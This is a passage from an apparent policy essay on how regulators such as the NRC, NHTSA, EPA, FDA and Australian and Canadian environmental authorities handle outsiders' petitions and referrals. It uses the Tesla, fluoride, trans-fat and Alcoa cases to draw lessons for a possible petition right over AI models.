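Since 2025 the NRC has been rewriting its procedures to benefit companies that want licences. An executive order of May 2025 gives it at most 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. In November 2025 the NRC (2025) rescinded, without asking for public comment, procedural rules that it considered redundant or inconsistent with statute, including some on managing hearings. It then proposed a much larger change in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) and published the final version on 3 November 2026.

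Hearings often took years. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026), they will now begin as soon as practicable after a licensing board admits a disputed issue, without waiting for the staff to finish their technical review. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC expects most cases to take 11 to 13.5 months and the simplest less than six. The rule covers proceedings announced from 3 December 2026. The NRC dropped two proposals that would have hurt local groups by restricting representation by people who aren't lawyers and by requiring arguments on the merits before the board had admitted an issue.

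Early hearings could help outsiders, because a board may reach their objections before the staff have settled on a conclusion. But after a set completion date, anyone who discovers a new problem must meet the stricter standard for reopening a closed record. Some of those people will have to petition instead, and the petition rules appear unchanged. Section 2.206 was last amended in 2023, according to the text in force in July 2026, and the new hearing schedules don't apply to enforcement. A neighbour who petitions to have a reactor examined is still entitled to an answer within a reasonable time, whereas a company that wants to build one now has a date for its answer.

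### Car defects and the 120-day deadline

Petitioners have a firmer timetable at NHTSA. Under section 30162 of the federal vehicle safety law, the agency must grant or deny a petition within 120 days. If it grants the petition, it must promptly begin a proceeding to decide whether to order a recall. If it denies the petition, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

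Petitioners may also be unable to get a court to review a refusal. In 1985 the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, petitioned NHTSA to reopen an investigation into Ford transmissions that owners said could slip from park into reverse. NHTSA refused. In *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole*, an appeals court first held that it could review the refusal, then reversed itself on rehearing in 1988. Under NHTSA's own regulation, the test was whether there was a reasonable possibility that an investigation would end in an order. But that possibility depended partly on the agency's resources and priorities, and the judges concluded that they had no standard for assessing those.

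The case matters for anyone drafting a similar right for AI. Congress set a deadline and required the agency to publish its reasons, but it did not specify the conditions under which the agency must grant a petition. Listing those conditions would have helped the Center more than requiring an explanation did.

The 120-day deadline is weak because nothing happens when NHTSA misses it, and a suit over the delay could win only an order to decide. NHTSA doesn't appear to publish figures on how often it meets the deadline. In two prominent cases, it took about ten months to act on a 2009 petition about Jeep fuel tanks and more than 15 months to deny one about Tesla's cars. These two cases don't show how often NHTSA is late, and prominent petitions may be unusually difficult.

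### The Tesla petition

In September 2019 Brian Sparks, an investor who was betting against Tesla's shares, petitioned NHTSA to investigate reports that the company's cars accelerated without warning. The petition covered about 500,000 vehicles and relied on complaints drivers had sent to the agency. With the ones Sparks added later, the complaints described around 200 crashes. Many drivers were sure they had been pressing the brake.

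Sparks had no way to check, because the records of pedal position were in the cars' crash recorders and Tesla's logs. NHTSA could obtain both. It denied the petition in January 2021, concluding that the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake in every crash for which it had data. It found no fault in the pedals, motors or brakes that could explain the crashes.

NHTSA formally refused to open an investigation, but it had carried out a good part of one in order to decide. Even a refusal like this would help the pharmacists with eleven dosing errors, because somebody would have read the model's logs. Sparks also didn't have to prove a defect before the agency would look. If NHTSA had asked him for the pedal data first, owners would still have only the complaints and Tesla's denials.

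Sparks's financial interest did little harm. Tesla attacked him as a short-seller, which he was, but the logs would have been the same whoever had petitioned. A more serious objection is that the logs record the signal the electronics received, not the movement of the driver's foot, and that much of the data came from Tesla, the company under suspicion. NHTSA's engineers could compare the data with other records from the crashes, but Sparks had to rely on their published account.

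### Are the petitions futile?

It is easy to argue that petitions to the NRC are futile. The agency has denied most of those it has decided, its inspector general found that it issued no orders in response to petitions over four years, and courts will rarely hear a petitioner whose request was denied. The commissioners responded in the Pilgrim Watch decision that a petitioner gets either full or partial relief or a written explanation of the denial.

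Written reasons have some value, but how much depends on what the agency did before writing them. The Tesla denial settled a question of fact that had worried many owners. A reply that the staff have already considered the issue settles much less, particularly when the petitioner's complaint is that they considered it badly. Petitions seem most useful when outsiders bring facts the regulator doesn't have, as Galatis did, or point out something it hasn't examined. They are a poor way to persuade an agency that has looked at the same evidence and disagrees.

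Petitions can also start a process that takes years to produce a result. In 2009, the Center for Auto Safety petitioned NHTSA, arguing that the position of the fuel tank in some older Jeeps made them likely to catch fire when hit from behind. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2010, and in 2013 it asked Chrysler to recall 2.7 million vehicles. Chrysler refused at first, then agreed to recall about 1.6 million and fit many of them with trailer hitches to protect the tank. It never accepted that the cars were defective. The Center got less than it wanted, nearly four years after it petitioned, but the agency might not have investigated without the petition.

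Ginsberg argued that the NRC shouldn't depend heavily on citizens to oversee safety. That's true, and a good reason to fund inspectors, but not much of a reason to ignore citizens who find a problem. Answering them takes a small share of the agency's staff time. Some NRC staff told the inspector general that they had spent more than 150 hours on a single petition. Even if five people had spent that long on every petition, the 38 petitions would have occupied about four full-time employees a year, out of the roughly 3,000 the agency then had.

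NHTSA receives tens of thousands of complaints about vehicles each year but only a handful of defect petitions, although owners can file either. Most people with a faulty car want to report it and have it fixed, and few will write out the facts and the legal order they are asking for. This is reassuring for an AI regulator, which might otherwise expect far more petitions than a nuclear regulator because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots.

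## Toxic chemicals: a 90-day deadline with a court behind it

People who petition the government about a chemical have more recourse than car owners, who can do almost nothing when NHTSA misses its 120-day deadline. Section 21 of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), which Congress passed in 1976, gives the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) 90 days to answer a petition. If EPA refuses or doesn't answer in time, the petitioner can take the request to a federal trial court, and for some requests the judge decides the scientific question without deferring to EPA.

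### Filing, waiting and suing

Under the U.S. Code, "any person" may petition EPA to issue, amend or repeal a rule that requires companies to test a chemical or report information about it, or that restricts or bans the chemical. Petitioners can also ask for certain orders, including some that limit new chemicals. The petition must set out the facts that, in the petitioner's view, make the action necessary. EPA may hold a hearing or investigate before it answers. If it grants the petition, it must "promptly" begin a proceeding, and if it denies the petition, it must publish its reasons in the Federal Register.

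A petitioner has 60 days to sue after EPA denies a petition. If EPA doesn't answer within 90 days, the law treats its silence as a denial, and the 60 days begin then. Someone who files on 1 March and hears nothing by 30 May can sue until 29 July.

Petitioners who miss that second deadline can lose the chance to challenge a refusal in court. In August 2010 EPA refused a request from conservation groups to ban lead in ammunition, saying it had no power to regulate ammunition. The groups sued in November, and a judge dismissed that claim as too late. In 2012, 101 groups filed a second petition, according to Judge David Tatel. EPA replied that the petition offered nothing new, and some of the groups sued. In 2014 Tatel's court accepted that the second petition counted as a new one, but agreed with EPA that it lacked the power to grant the request.

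### A judge who starts afresh

When a court reviews an agency's decision, it normally asks whether the agency acted reasonably on the information it had. In a de novo proceeding, the judge instead hears the evidence and decides independently. The petitioner must prove the case by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not true.

Section 21 lets a judge weigh the science afresh only for petitions to *issue* a rule or order. A petition to amend or repeal an existing rule gets the ordinary, more deferential review. Fresh review is therefore available to a campaign group that wants an unregulated chemical banned, but not to a manufacturer that wants an existing ban loosened or a campaign group that wants it tightened.

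A petitioner seeking a restriction or ban must show that the chemical "presents an unreasonable risk", regardless of costs or other "nonrisk factors". A risk to an especially vulnerable group, such as pregnant women, is enough. For a testing requirement, the petitioner must show that EPA has too little information to evaluate the chemical. It must also show either that the chemical *may* present an unreasonable risk or that large quantities of it reach people or the environment.

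The standard for a ban is a poor test for opening a review, because the petitioner has to prove at trial much of what EPA's own evaluation would have to establish. The standard for requiring testing is more sensible. If a similar law covered AI models, the pharmacists with eleven dosing errors could show that a model might be dangerous, and that nobody had checked, long before they could prove it was dangerous.

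Even so, petitions for testing often fail. In 2017, EPA denied two petitions about flame retardants because the petitioners had not shown that existing data were insufficient. It later gave similar reasons for refusing to require tests of fertiliser waste and of the plastic film around dishwasher pods. An outsider has to prove that EPA lacks information, although EPA and the manufacturers know much better what information they have.

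### What the court can order

If the petitioner proves its case, the court "shall order" EPA to begin the proceeding the petition requested. EPA, not the court, then writes the rule. It still has to propose one, take public comments and consider costs and alternatives, and it might end up with something much milder than the ban the petitioner wanted.

The court can let EPA wait if the risk is smaller than others EPA is already tackling and EPA lacks the resources to do both. The court sets the length of the delay. This is close to Justice Marshall's position in *Chaney*. EPA can plead limited resources, but it has to convince a judge that its other work is more urgent.

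The law sets no date for finishing the proceeding. In November 2011 EPA partly granted a petition about chemicals used in oil and gas drilling, but it didn't publish even a preliminary call for comments until May 2014. In November 2023 it agreed to consider regulating 6PPD, a tyre chemical that three Native American tribes wanted banned, and it published a similar call a year later. Petitioners facing delays at that stage can bring only an ordinary claim for unreasonable delay.

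A partial grant can also leave petitioners worse off than a refusal. In 2020, six groups asked EPA to order tests of 54 PFAS, long-lasting industrial chemicals, from a factory in North Carolina. EPA refused in January 2021, then granted the petition after reconsidering it under a new administration. But its first test orders would provide data on only 30 of the 54. When the petitioners sued for the rest, a federal judge dismissed the case in 2023 because EPA had granted the petition, and section 21 allows a lawsuit only if EPA denies a petition or fails to answer it.

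### What happened to the petitions

EPA's *TSCA Section 21* lists 41 petitions since September 2007, or roughly two a year. The petitioners include state governments, tribes, trade groups and individuals. The 34 filed since August 2010 fared as follows:

| Outcome | Petitions |
|---|---|
| Denied, including one that EPA refused to treat as new | 24 |
| Granted at least in part, including one after an earlier denial | 4 |
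| Withdrawn | 5 |
| No outcome listed | 1 |

Some of the denials were easy. In August 2021, one man asked EPA to regulate cigarettes and then cosmetics, neither of which TSCA covers. EPA denied other petitions because it found that they were too vague or that states were already dealing with the problem.

The deadline seems to work well. For 19 of these petitions, the list gives dates for both the filing and the answer. EPA answered 15 of them in full within 90 days, 14 of them between day 85 and day 90. The slowest answer took 111 days. NHTSA, which has a deadline but no court behind it, took more than 15 months to answer the Tesla petition. EPA may just be better organised than NHTSA, but so many answers in the last six days suggest that its officials are working to the deadline.

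EPA's list doesn't record lawsuits, but at least seven of the 34 petitions led to one, including the two about ammunition. Two others asked for more reporting on asbestos. EPA refused both, and in December 2020 a judge held that the refusals were arbitrary. EPA settled and issued a reporting rule in 2023, less than five years after the first of the two petitions. The newest case is about a petition to ban hydrogen fluoride, a highly toxic chemical, at the oil refineries that use it. EPA denied the petition on 12 May 2025, exactly 90 days after receiving it, and the petitioners sued, according to Bergeson & Campbell, a law firm that follows these petitions.

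Companies use section 21 too. Between March and May 2025, EPA received five petitions from industry or its allies to loosen rules adopted under President Biden. All five petitioners later withdrew, without explanation according to Inside EPA's *EPA Closes Out Last Pending TSCA Section 21 Petition Seeking Rule Changes* (2025). One withdrew on day 89 and another, the American Chemistry Council, on day 113. EPA's list shows no answer to the Council before it withdrew. The Council could have sued over the silence but apparently saw no need to with a sympathetic regulator. That November, EPA proposed exemptions from a PFAS reporting rule much like those a coalition of chemical companies had requested.

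Neither Congress nor EPA appears to have changed the procedure in 2025 or 2026. The last important amendment was in June 2016, when Congress told courts to ignore costs in judging whether a risk is unreasonable. Opponents of water fluoridation petitioned EPA five months later.

### Fluoride: nine and a half years

Many American communities add fluoride to drinking water to prevent tooth decay, usually at 0.7 milligrams per litre (mg/L). In November 2016 the Fluoride Action Network, Food & Water Watch and four other groups asked EPA to ban the practice because they believed fluoride could harm children's developing brains.

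| Date | Step | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| 23 November 2016 | Petition | |
| 17 February 2017 | EPA denies it | 86 days |
| April 2017 | The petitioners sue | 2 months |
| June 2020 | First trial | 3 years 2 months |
| January–February 2024 | Second trial | 3 years 7 months |
| 24 September 2024 | Judgment against EPA | 7 months |
| 17 January 2025 | EPA appeals | Nearly 4 months |
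| 21 May 2026 | Appeals court sets the judgment aside | 16 months |

Early in the case, EPA asked Judge Edward Chen in San Francisco to consider only the evidence the agency had when it denied the petition. He ruled in *Food & Water Watch, Inc. v. United States EPA* (2018) that a de novo proceeding was not so limited. EPA's limit would have made him ignore any study published after February 2017. Its position was not unreasonable, though, since without the limit a petitioner could submit a weak petition and save its best evidence for trial.

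Chen did not rule after the first trial. He wanted to see a review of fluoride and brain development by the National Toxicology Program (NTP), a federal research body, so he put the case on hold until the review was further along. He then held a second trial, with experts on both sides.

### How the judge assessed the risk

Chen's judgment compares the hazard level, at which fluoride appears to cause harm, with the level to which people are exposed. Regulators want a wide margin between the two because some people are more sensitive than others and the studies are imperfect. EPA's usual minimum is a factor of ten.

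One of Chen's calculations took 4 mg/L in drinking water as the hazard level, a figure he considered generous to EPA. Dividing it by ten gives a safe level of 0.4 mg/L. Treated water contains 0.7 mg/L, which is nearly double that level and leaves a margin of less than six instead of ten. Chen thought dividing by 100 was more appropriate because 4 mg/L was the lowest level at which researchers had observed harm, and harm might begin lower. That would make the safe level 0.04 mg/L.

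The other calculation used fluoride in pregnant women's urine. A pooled analysis of several studies of mothers and children linked 0.28 mg/L to a one-point drop in a child's IQ. Chen put the median for pregnant women in the United States at about 0.8 mg/L, with 1.89 mg/L among the more heavily exposed, so there was no margin. This comparison is weaker evidence against fluoridation, since urine also contains fluoride from tea, food and toothpaste.

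The judge concluded that fluoridation at 0.7 mg/L posed an unreasonable risk of lowering children's IQ and ordered EPA to act, but let the agency choose how. He acknowledged that he had not concluded with certainty that fluoridated water was harmful.

EPA had argued that the effects at low doses were too uncertain, and the NTP's final review gave that argument some support. The review found with moderate confidence that exposure above 1.5 mg/L was associated with lower IQ, but had too little data to determine whether 0.7 mg/L was. Chen and EPA disagreed mainly about how to treat that uncertainty. If harm is plausible at about twice the level people drink, a regulator that insists on a tenfold margin should be worried, even without a study showing harm at 0.7 mg/L.

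In a letter urging EPA to appeal, the American Dental Association (ADA, 2025) and other dental and health organisations called the ruling "a fundamental misunderstanding and misapplication" of the scientific literature. The association later argued that the court had not properly weighed fluoridation's benefits, according to ADA News' *U.S. Court of Appeals overturns lower court judgement in EPA fluoride case*. The statute partly explains this, because it keeps nonrisk factors out of the court's decision and lets EPA consider a chemical's benefits later, when it writes the rule. It is debatable whether reducing tooth decay is a "nonrisk" factor, though, since decay is itself a health problem.

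### The appeal

The Biden administration appealed three days before it left office, and the Trump administration continued the case (Bergeson, Engler and colleagues, 2026, *Appellate Court Vacates and Remands District Court Decision in TSCA Fluoride Case*). According to Mondaq's *Trump EPA Seeks Reversal of Ruling That Typical Levels of Drinking Water*, EPA objected that Chen had relied on evidence outside the petition and that his approach would let judges make rules. It also challenged the plaintiffs' standing to sue, because the only relevant person who had given evidence of an injury had water that naturally contained fluoride. EPA did not ask the appeals court to review Chen's findings about fluoride.

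In *Food & Water Watch v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (2026), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel reversed Chen's ruling on procedural grounds. In American courts, the parties decide which issues and evidence to present, and the judge acts as a neutral referee. Both sides had agreed not to use the NTP's review at the first trial, and both later asked Chen to decide on the evidence from that trial. He refused and waited for the review. The panel held that he had abused his discretion by "commandeering the case". It told him to rule again using only the first trial's evidence and to reconsider whether the plaintiffs had standing.

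The decision is narrow. As the law firm Beveridge & Diamond notes in *Ninth Circuit Vacates Order Requiring EPA to Regulate Fluoridation of Drinking Water*, the judges did not decide whether fluoridation is dangerous. They accepted the extra evidence from the first trial because both sides had introduced some, but left open whether section 21 allows such evidence in other circumstances. The ruling also sets no precedent, according to E&E News' *Court overturns landmark fluoride ruling, sides with EPA*.

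Still, the ruling has an odd effect, because Chen must now judge a health risk on evidence from 2020, without the government's own review. In their request for a rehearing, the plaintiffs said EPA itself had called that review "indisputably central" to the case, according to *Appeals Court Was Wrong to Throw Out Landmark Water Fluoridation Ruling*, an article from tdefender, an outlet that campaigns against fluoridation. They also obtained an extension until 18 October 2026 to petition the Supreme Court, according to the Court's docket for *Food & Water Watch v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). There appears to have been no new judgment.

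The lawsuit may have changed policy anyway. Campaigners say more than 80 communities, as well as Utah and Florida, have voted to end fluoridation since Chen's judgment. E&E News reports that EPA is separately reviewing fluoride under drinking water law. It is hard to say how much of this the judgment caused, because the new health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., also opposes fluoridation.

### The cost of using the court

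The 90-day deadline worked as Congress intended in the fluoride case, because EPA had to answer and the petitioners could challenge its answer. But the lawsuit took more than seven years to reach a judgment, which stood for 20 months. That delay is perhaps tolerable for a chemical that people have drunk for decades, but a developer could release and withdraw several generations of AI models in that time.

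The case was also expensive. A petitioner who wants a judge to assess risk from scratch needs toxicologists and epidemiologists who can write reports and withstand cross-examination by government lawyers. In December 2025 the plaintiffs asked for $9.5 million in legal fees, according to Law360's *Food & Water Watch, Inc. et al v. Environmental Protection Agency*. Section 21 lets a court make EPA pay for a petitioner's lawyers and experts, which helps groups that can afford to wait for the money. The plaintiffs had won when they made their request, but the appeals court has since overturned that win.

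### Are judges fit to assess scientific risk?

There are good reasons to doubt it. Chen is a lawyer who had to choose between competing experts on how to read studies of children's IQ, while EPA employs people who do such work every day. A trial also concentrates on one chemical, whereas an agency can compare hundreds and deal with the worst first. And new studies keep appearing after the evidence closes. An agency can wait for an important one, but when Chen tried to do the same, the appeals court held that a judge may not.

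But judges already examine the science when companies sue. In September 2026 another appeals court struck down EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Vacates EPA's Methylene-Chloride Risk-Management Rule Under TSCA* calls the court's review of EPA's scientific decisions "deep and scathing." EPA had spent about ten years evaluating the solvent and writing the rule, according to National Law Review's *What's Next for the Future of TSCA*. Courts may be bad at judging EPA's science, but if they are competent to decide that EPA has overstated a risk, they should also be able to decide that it has understated one.

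A mistake under section 21 is also easier to correct. If Chen was wrong about fluoride, EPA would have had to begin a rulemaking, in which its own scientists could examine the evidence and the dental associations could object. That would have wasted time and might have frightened people about their water, but it would not have banned anything by itself. A mistaken refusal by EPA would have left children exposed with no proceeding under way.

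A court may also be useful without retrying the science. Chen was the judge in the asbestos cases too, and he asked whether EPA had good reasons for refusing to collect more information, which did not require him to measure the danger of asbestos. He found that EPA didn't have good reasons, and the petitioners got a rule.

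## Food ingredients and industrial projects: when the developer decides whether it is reviewed

The FDA regulates food ingredients, which the Toxic Substances Control Act doesn't cover, but the agency is never told about some of them. US law lets a manufacturer conclude that its own ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) and sell it without telling anyone. AI developers judge their own thresholds in a similar way, though food companies have done so for much longer.

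### How an ingredient avoids review

In 1958 Congress required manufacturers to prove to the FDA that a new food additive was safe before selling it. The FDA must publish notice of each application and of its decision, and anyone harmed by the decision may object, request a hearing and go to court. Congress exempted substances, such as vinegar and baking powder, that qualified experts generally recognise as safe based on scientific evidence or, for ingredients in use before 1958, long experience.

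The statute doesn't require a company to ask the FDA whether an ingredient is generally recognized as safe (GRAS). A company that decides its ingredient is GRAS therefore avoids the approval process, and outsiders lose the notice, the chance to object and the hearing that come with it.

FDA rules require a GRAS conclusion based on science to have evidence of the same quantity and quality as an additive approval, and the main evidence must be generally available to experts. But if the company doesn't disclose its conclusion, nobody else can check whether it met that standard.

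Companies may notify the FDA voluntarily. The agency then has 180 days, plus a possible 90 more, to evaluate the notice. It can reply that it has no questions or that the notice doesn't provide a sufficient basis for the company's conclusion. Before the FDA replies, the company can ask it to stop evaluating, and the FDA then sends a letter confirming that it has stopped. A company that expects a bad answer can therefore avoid getting one and continue to rely on its own conclusion. The FDA publishes these letters and can still take enforcement action, but the company doesn't have to withdraw the ingredient. Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026) reports that the FDA has cited products that stayed on the market after such letters as one reason for changing the system.

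### How many ingredients the FDA hasn't seen

Nobody has a reliable count of the substances that have reached the market without notice to the FDA. Holland & Knight report that there were at least 1,000 by 2011, but don't explain the figure. It matches an estimate that Neltner and colleagues published that year for the Pew Charitable Trusts, a research and policy organisation. In 2014 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, searched public sources for specific products and identified 275 chemicals from 56 companies that appeared to be on sale without notice. This is better evidence for each chemical, but the total is surely too low because the search could not find ingredients that companies didn't advertise.

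The FDA expects that more than 1,000 substances already on the market could use a simplified notice under its proposed reform, according to Mondaq's *FDA’s Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026). Companies had filed just over 1,200 voluntary notices by March 2025. The figures cover different periods, but they suggest that unreported ingredients are a large share of the total.

*Food Safety* (2010), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the FDA generally had no information about ingredients whose makers hadn't notified it, and had not checked whether companies were making their decisions properly. The agency was also supposed to reconsider GRAS ingredients as new evidence emerged, but hadn't done so systematically since the 1980s. Between 2004 and 2008, outsiders filed 11 petitions asking it to reconsider GRAS substances, including salt and trans fats, and the FDA had decided only one.

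GAO made six recommendations and has closed four. The two still open would matter most to outsiders. One is for the FDA to require companies to tell it about their decisions, and the other is for it to reconsider old ingredients more systematically, with enough staff to answer petitions on time.

### The court's answer

Five advocacy groups sued over the voluntary system in 2017. The court let two of them, the Center for Food Safety and the Environmental Defense Fund, continue because of the harm to their members. They argued that the FDA had handed its duty to keep food safe to the companies it regulates, and that the agency couldn't assess the combined effect of chemicals in people's diets without knowing which chemicals were there.

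The judge ruled for the FDA in Broderick (2021), *Opinion & Order*. He reasoned that the agency hadn't given away any power, because companies would have had the same freedom if it had made no rule. The statute didn't say whether companies had to notify the FDA, and he found it reasonable for the agency to spend its limited resources elsewhere. Companies were also submitting about 34 notices a year, up from about eight petitions a year under an earlier, slower procedure.

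That increase shows that the new procedure was easier to use, but companies still may not have been reporting the ingredients that most needed checking, since a company with doubtful evidence has the least reason to submit it. Broderick agreed that the groups' concerns were legitimate, but said they would have to seek a remedy from Congress.

He relied on *Chevron* deference, a doctrine that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a new challenge might turn out differently, though the statute still contains no express duty to notify.

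### A notice requirement without an approval requirement

Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. told the FDA on 10 March 2025 to explore ending the sale of GRAS ingredients without notice to the agency. The FDA published its proposal, *Substances Generally Recognized as Safe* (2026), in August, with comments due by 9 December. It was still only a proposal that autumn, so notice was still voluntary.

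The FDA's proposal would require companies to notify the agency about most GRAS ingredients. They could start selling an ingredient before the agency finished its evaluation, which might take up to 360 days. For ingredients already on the market, they could file a shorter notice without the underlying safety data. A company could no longer avoid review by asking the FDA to stop evaluating its notice, because it would not have met its duty to notify, according to DLA Piper's *FDA proposes mandatory GRAS notification program and expanded oversight of food ingredients* (2026).

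But failing to notify wouldn't make an ingredient unlawful. It would make the FDA more likely to examine the ingredient later, which is a weak threat if the agency doesn't know the ingredient exists. The proposal is cautious partly because the FDA's legal authority is uncertain. In 2016 the agency conceded that it had no express power to require notices. Gibson Dunn's *FDA Proposes Mandatory GRAS Notification for Food Substances* (2026) reports that the FDA's acting commissioner described the new proposal as respecting the limits of the agency's authority.

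Even so, the change would help outsiders. A researcher can't petition about an ingredient she has never heard of, and public notices would give her its name, its use and the company involved. She would still need the FDA to respond to her petition.

### Fred Kummerow's petition

In August 2009, Fred Kummerow, a University of Illinois biochemist who had studied heart disease for decades, petitioned the FDA to ban partially hydrogenated oils, the main source of artificial trans fat in food. Manufacturers had long treated these oils as "generally recognized as safe" (GRAS) because they were in use before 1958.

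FDA regulations gave the agency 180 days to respond, until early February 2010. It had issued no final response by August 2013, when Kummerow, then 98, sued. According to Courthouse News, he asked the court to order the agency to answer, and to ban the oils unless a full review found new evidence that they were safe.

| Date | Step | Time since petition |
|---|---|---|
| August 2009 | Petition | |
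| February 2010 | 180-day period ends | 6 months |
| August 2013 | Kummerow sues | 4 years |
| November 2013 | FDA's tentative decision against the oils | 4 years 3 months |
| June 2015 | Final decision | 5 years 10 months |
| June 2018 | Deadline for companies to comply | 8 years 10 months |

The FDA's regulation sets no automatic consequence for missing the 180-day deadline. Unlike the chemicals law, it doesn't treat silence as a refusal, and silence doesn't ban an ingredient or open a review either. The agency can also meet the deadline without deciding anything, by sending a tentative response that explains why it needs longer. In a dispute over mercury in seafood, a complaint published by Earthjustice says the FDA sent the petitioners a cursory letter more than 200 days after its response was due.

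Kummerow's suit over unreasonable delay let him ask for a court-enforceable deadline, though such an order would normally have left the FDA to decide how to answer. Other petitioners who sued got mixed results. Michael Weber asked the FDA in 2008 to ban wheat gluten in medicines or require labels, and sued in 2015. The agency then granted part of his petition and denied the rest, according to Public Citizen's *Weber v. Food and Drug Administration*. Public Citizen also reports that when the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, sued over its unanswered petition about deadly bacteria in oysters, the FDA responded by denying the petition.

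Kummerow's lawsuit may have affected the timing of the FDA's decision on trans fats, but there is no good evidence that it changed the result. The FDA announced its tentative decision only three months after he sued, so it must already have been working on a decision of that size. The same consumer group had petitioned about trans fats in 2004, the scientific case had been growing for years, and the FDA said in its final decision that it was responding only "in part" to the petitions.

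The legal test also helped. For its *Final Determination Regarding Partially Hydrogenated Oils* (2015), the FDA had to find that qualified experts no longer agreed the oils were safe, not prove that every use was dangerous. A "genuine dispute" among experts is enough to rule out GRAS status. The oils then became food additives, and any company that wanted to keep using them had to prove a reasonable certainty of no harm. A food industry association tried, and the FDA rejected its petition in 2018.

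This would be a sensible threshold test for AI. A developer could rely on its own judgment that a model is safe until qualified outsiders showed a genuine dispute about it, and would then have to face a review. The pharmacists with eleven dosing errors might be able to show such a dispute with the support of a few independent experts. The developer would object, with some reason, that AI experts disagree about almost everything, so the dispute would have to concern a particular model and a particular danger. Somebody would also have to decide that the dispute was genuine. The FDA did this for trans fats, but took nearly six years after Kummerow's petition.

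### Projects that refer themselves

Governments can't assess the environmental effects of every new building, road and mine, so somebody has to identify the projects that need it. Australia's federal government leaves this mainly to the developer. Western Australia and Canada give outsiders a formal role:

| Law | Who can formally raise a project | Who decides whether to assess it |
|---|---|---|
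| Australia, *Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999* | The developer and, in some cases, government bodies | The federal environment minister or the minister's delegate |
| Western Australia, *Environmental Protection Act 1986*, section 38 | Any person, if the proposal is significant | The state's Environmental Protection Authority |
| Canada, *Impact Assessment Act*, section 9 | Any person, by asking the minister to designate the project | The minister, then the federal assessment agency |

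Under Australian federal law, a developer must refer a project if it thinks the project needs approval, for instance because the project may significantly affect a threatened species. A developer that wrongly decides not to refer a project can face heavy penalties, but only if someone discovers that it should have referred it.

*Lots of loss with little scrutiny* (Ward and colleagues, 2019) compared maps of land clearing between 2000 and 2017 with maps of where threatened species might live, to estimate how much this system misses. About 7.7 million hectares of potential habitat had been cleared, and developers and landholders had not referred 93% of it for federal assessment. Many clearings were small, some were exempt, and the maps show only possible habitat, so this doesn't prove that they broke the law 93% of the time. But if even a modest share of the unreferred clearing needed approval,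 self-referral missed a great deal.

An outsider who spots an unreferred project can write to the minister, who can call for a referral but doesn't have to. The outsider can also ask the Federal Court for an injunction, and the Act grants standing to people and groups with a record of conservation work. In *Booth v Bosworth* (2001), the conservationist Carol Booth sued lychee farmers in Queensland who were killing thousands of spectacled flying foxes with an electric grid. The farmers had no federal approval, and the court ordered them to stop, but Booth first had to prove that the killing had a significant impact on a World Heritage area.

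Parliament passed a major reform of the Act in November 2025. The reform provided for larger penalties, orders to stop harmful work, and a national environmental protection agency due to start in July 2026. These changes make it riskier for a developer to stay silent, but they don't give the public a general right to refer somebody else's project.

If there is substantial new information, outsiders have a right to ask the minister to reconsider an earlier decision that a project needed no approval. Environmental groups used this right to challenge a 2012 decision on salmon farming in Macquarie Harbour, Tasmania, because of the danger to the Maugean skate, a rare fish. In March 2025, while their requests were pending, Parliament changed the law to stop the minister from reopening decisions of that kind. The right had become a threat to the salmon industry, which had more support in Parliament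 than protecting the skate did.

### Western Australia: anyone may refer

In Western Australia, an outsider can refer a project directly to the Environmental Protection Authority. The Authority must then decide whether to assess the project, and it must publish its decision. It can refuse if it thinks the effects are too small or another regulator can manage them. If it decides to assess the project, the developer generally commits an offence by going ahead before the environment minister approves.

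This changes the developer's incentives as well as the outsider's options. A mining company that doesn't refer its project can no longer assume that the Authority will do nothing, so it may prefer to refer the project itself, with its own description and evidence. The outsider also doesn't need a complete scientific case, because the Authority can seek information from the developer. Anyone drafting a similar right for AI would need to give the regulator the same power to seek information.

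Alcoa, an American aluminium company, has mined bauxite in Western Australia's jarrah forests since the 1960s. In 2023 a campaign group, the WA Forest Alliance, referred the company's mining plans to the Authority, which decided that December to assess them. The state government then exempted Alcoa from the usual ban on proceeding, so that it could keep mining during the assessment. The exemption was understandable, because a sudden halt would have threatened jobs at the mines and refineries, but it also meant that Alcoa could clear some of the forest under review before the assessment was finished.

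Separately, Alcoa agreed in February 2026 to pay A$55 million over forest it had cleared without federal approval between 2019 and 2025. The company maintained that it had complied with the law. The federal minister gave it a temporary exemption, so here, too, it could keep working while its plans were assessed. But under the federal system, no outsider had been able to make a formal referral during the years of clearing.

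The Authority doesn't appear to publish a success rate for referrals by outsiders. One well-known success can't show how many others it turned down.

### Canada: a reasoned answer in 90 days

Canada's law applies automatically to types of project on a government list, such as large mines. Anyone can ask the environment minister to designate a project that isn't on the list. The minister must reply within 90 days, give reasons and post the reply online. The federal assessment agency can pause the 90-day period in circumstances set by regulation. As with the FDA's 180-day deadline, a late reply doesn't automatically bring the project under the law.

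The minister may, but need not, designate a project that could cause harm within federal jurisdiction, such as harm to fish or to Indigenous peoples. Under amendments made in June 2024, the minister can also consider whether another process, such as a provincial assessment, would address the harm. Designation starts a planning stage, after which the agency decides whether a full assessment is needed. In the meantime, the developer must not carry out work that could cause such harm.

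Ministers have received dozens of requests since the Act took effect in 2019 and granted only a handful. At least four succeeded in 2020 and 2021, for three coal mining projects and an Ontario highway. The low rate suggests that a duty to give reasons leaves a minister with plenty of freedom. Ministers may still have been right to refuse the others, because many of those projects faced provincial reviews and anyone can file a weak request.

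One of the successful requests concerned an expansion of the Vista coal mine in Alberta. The minister refused to designate it in December 2019, received further requests, and changed his mind in July 2020. The written refusal may have helped the objectors, since they could see which arguments they had to answer. But the Ermineskin Cree Nation, which had agreements with the mine's owner and expected to benefit from the expansion, had not been consulted. It went to court and won in 2021, so the minister had to decide again, and he designated the project a second time. A request for review can therefore harm outsiders as well as protect them, and a fair procedure has to include consulting people who want the project to go ahead.

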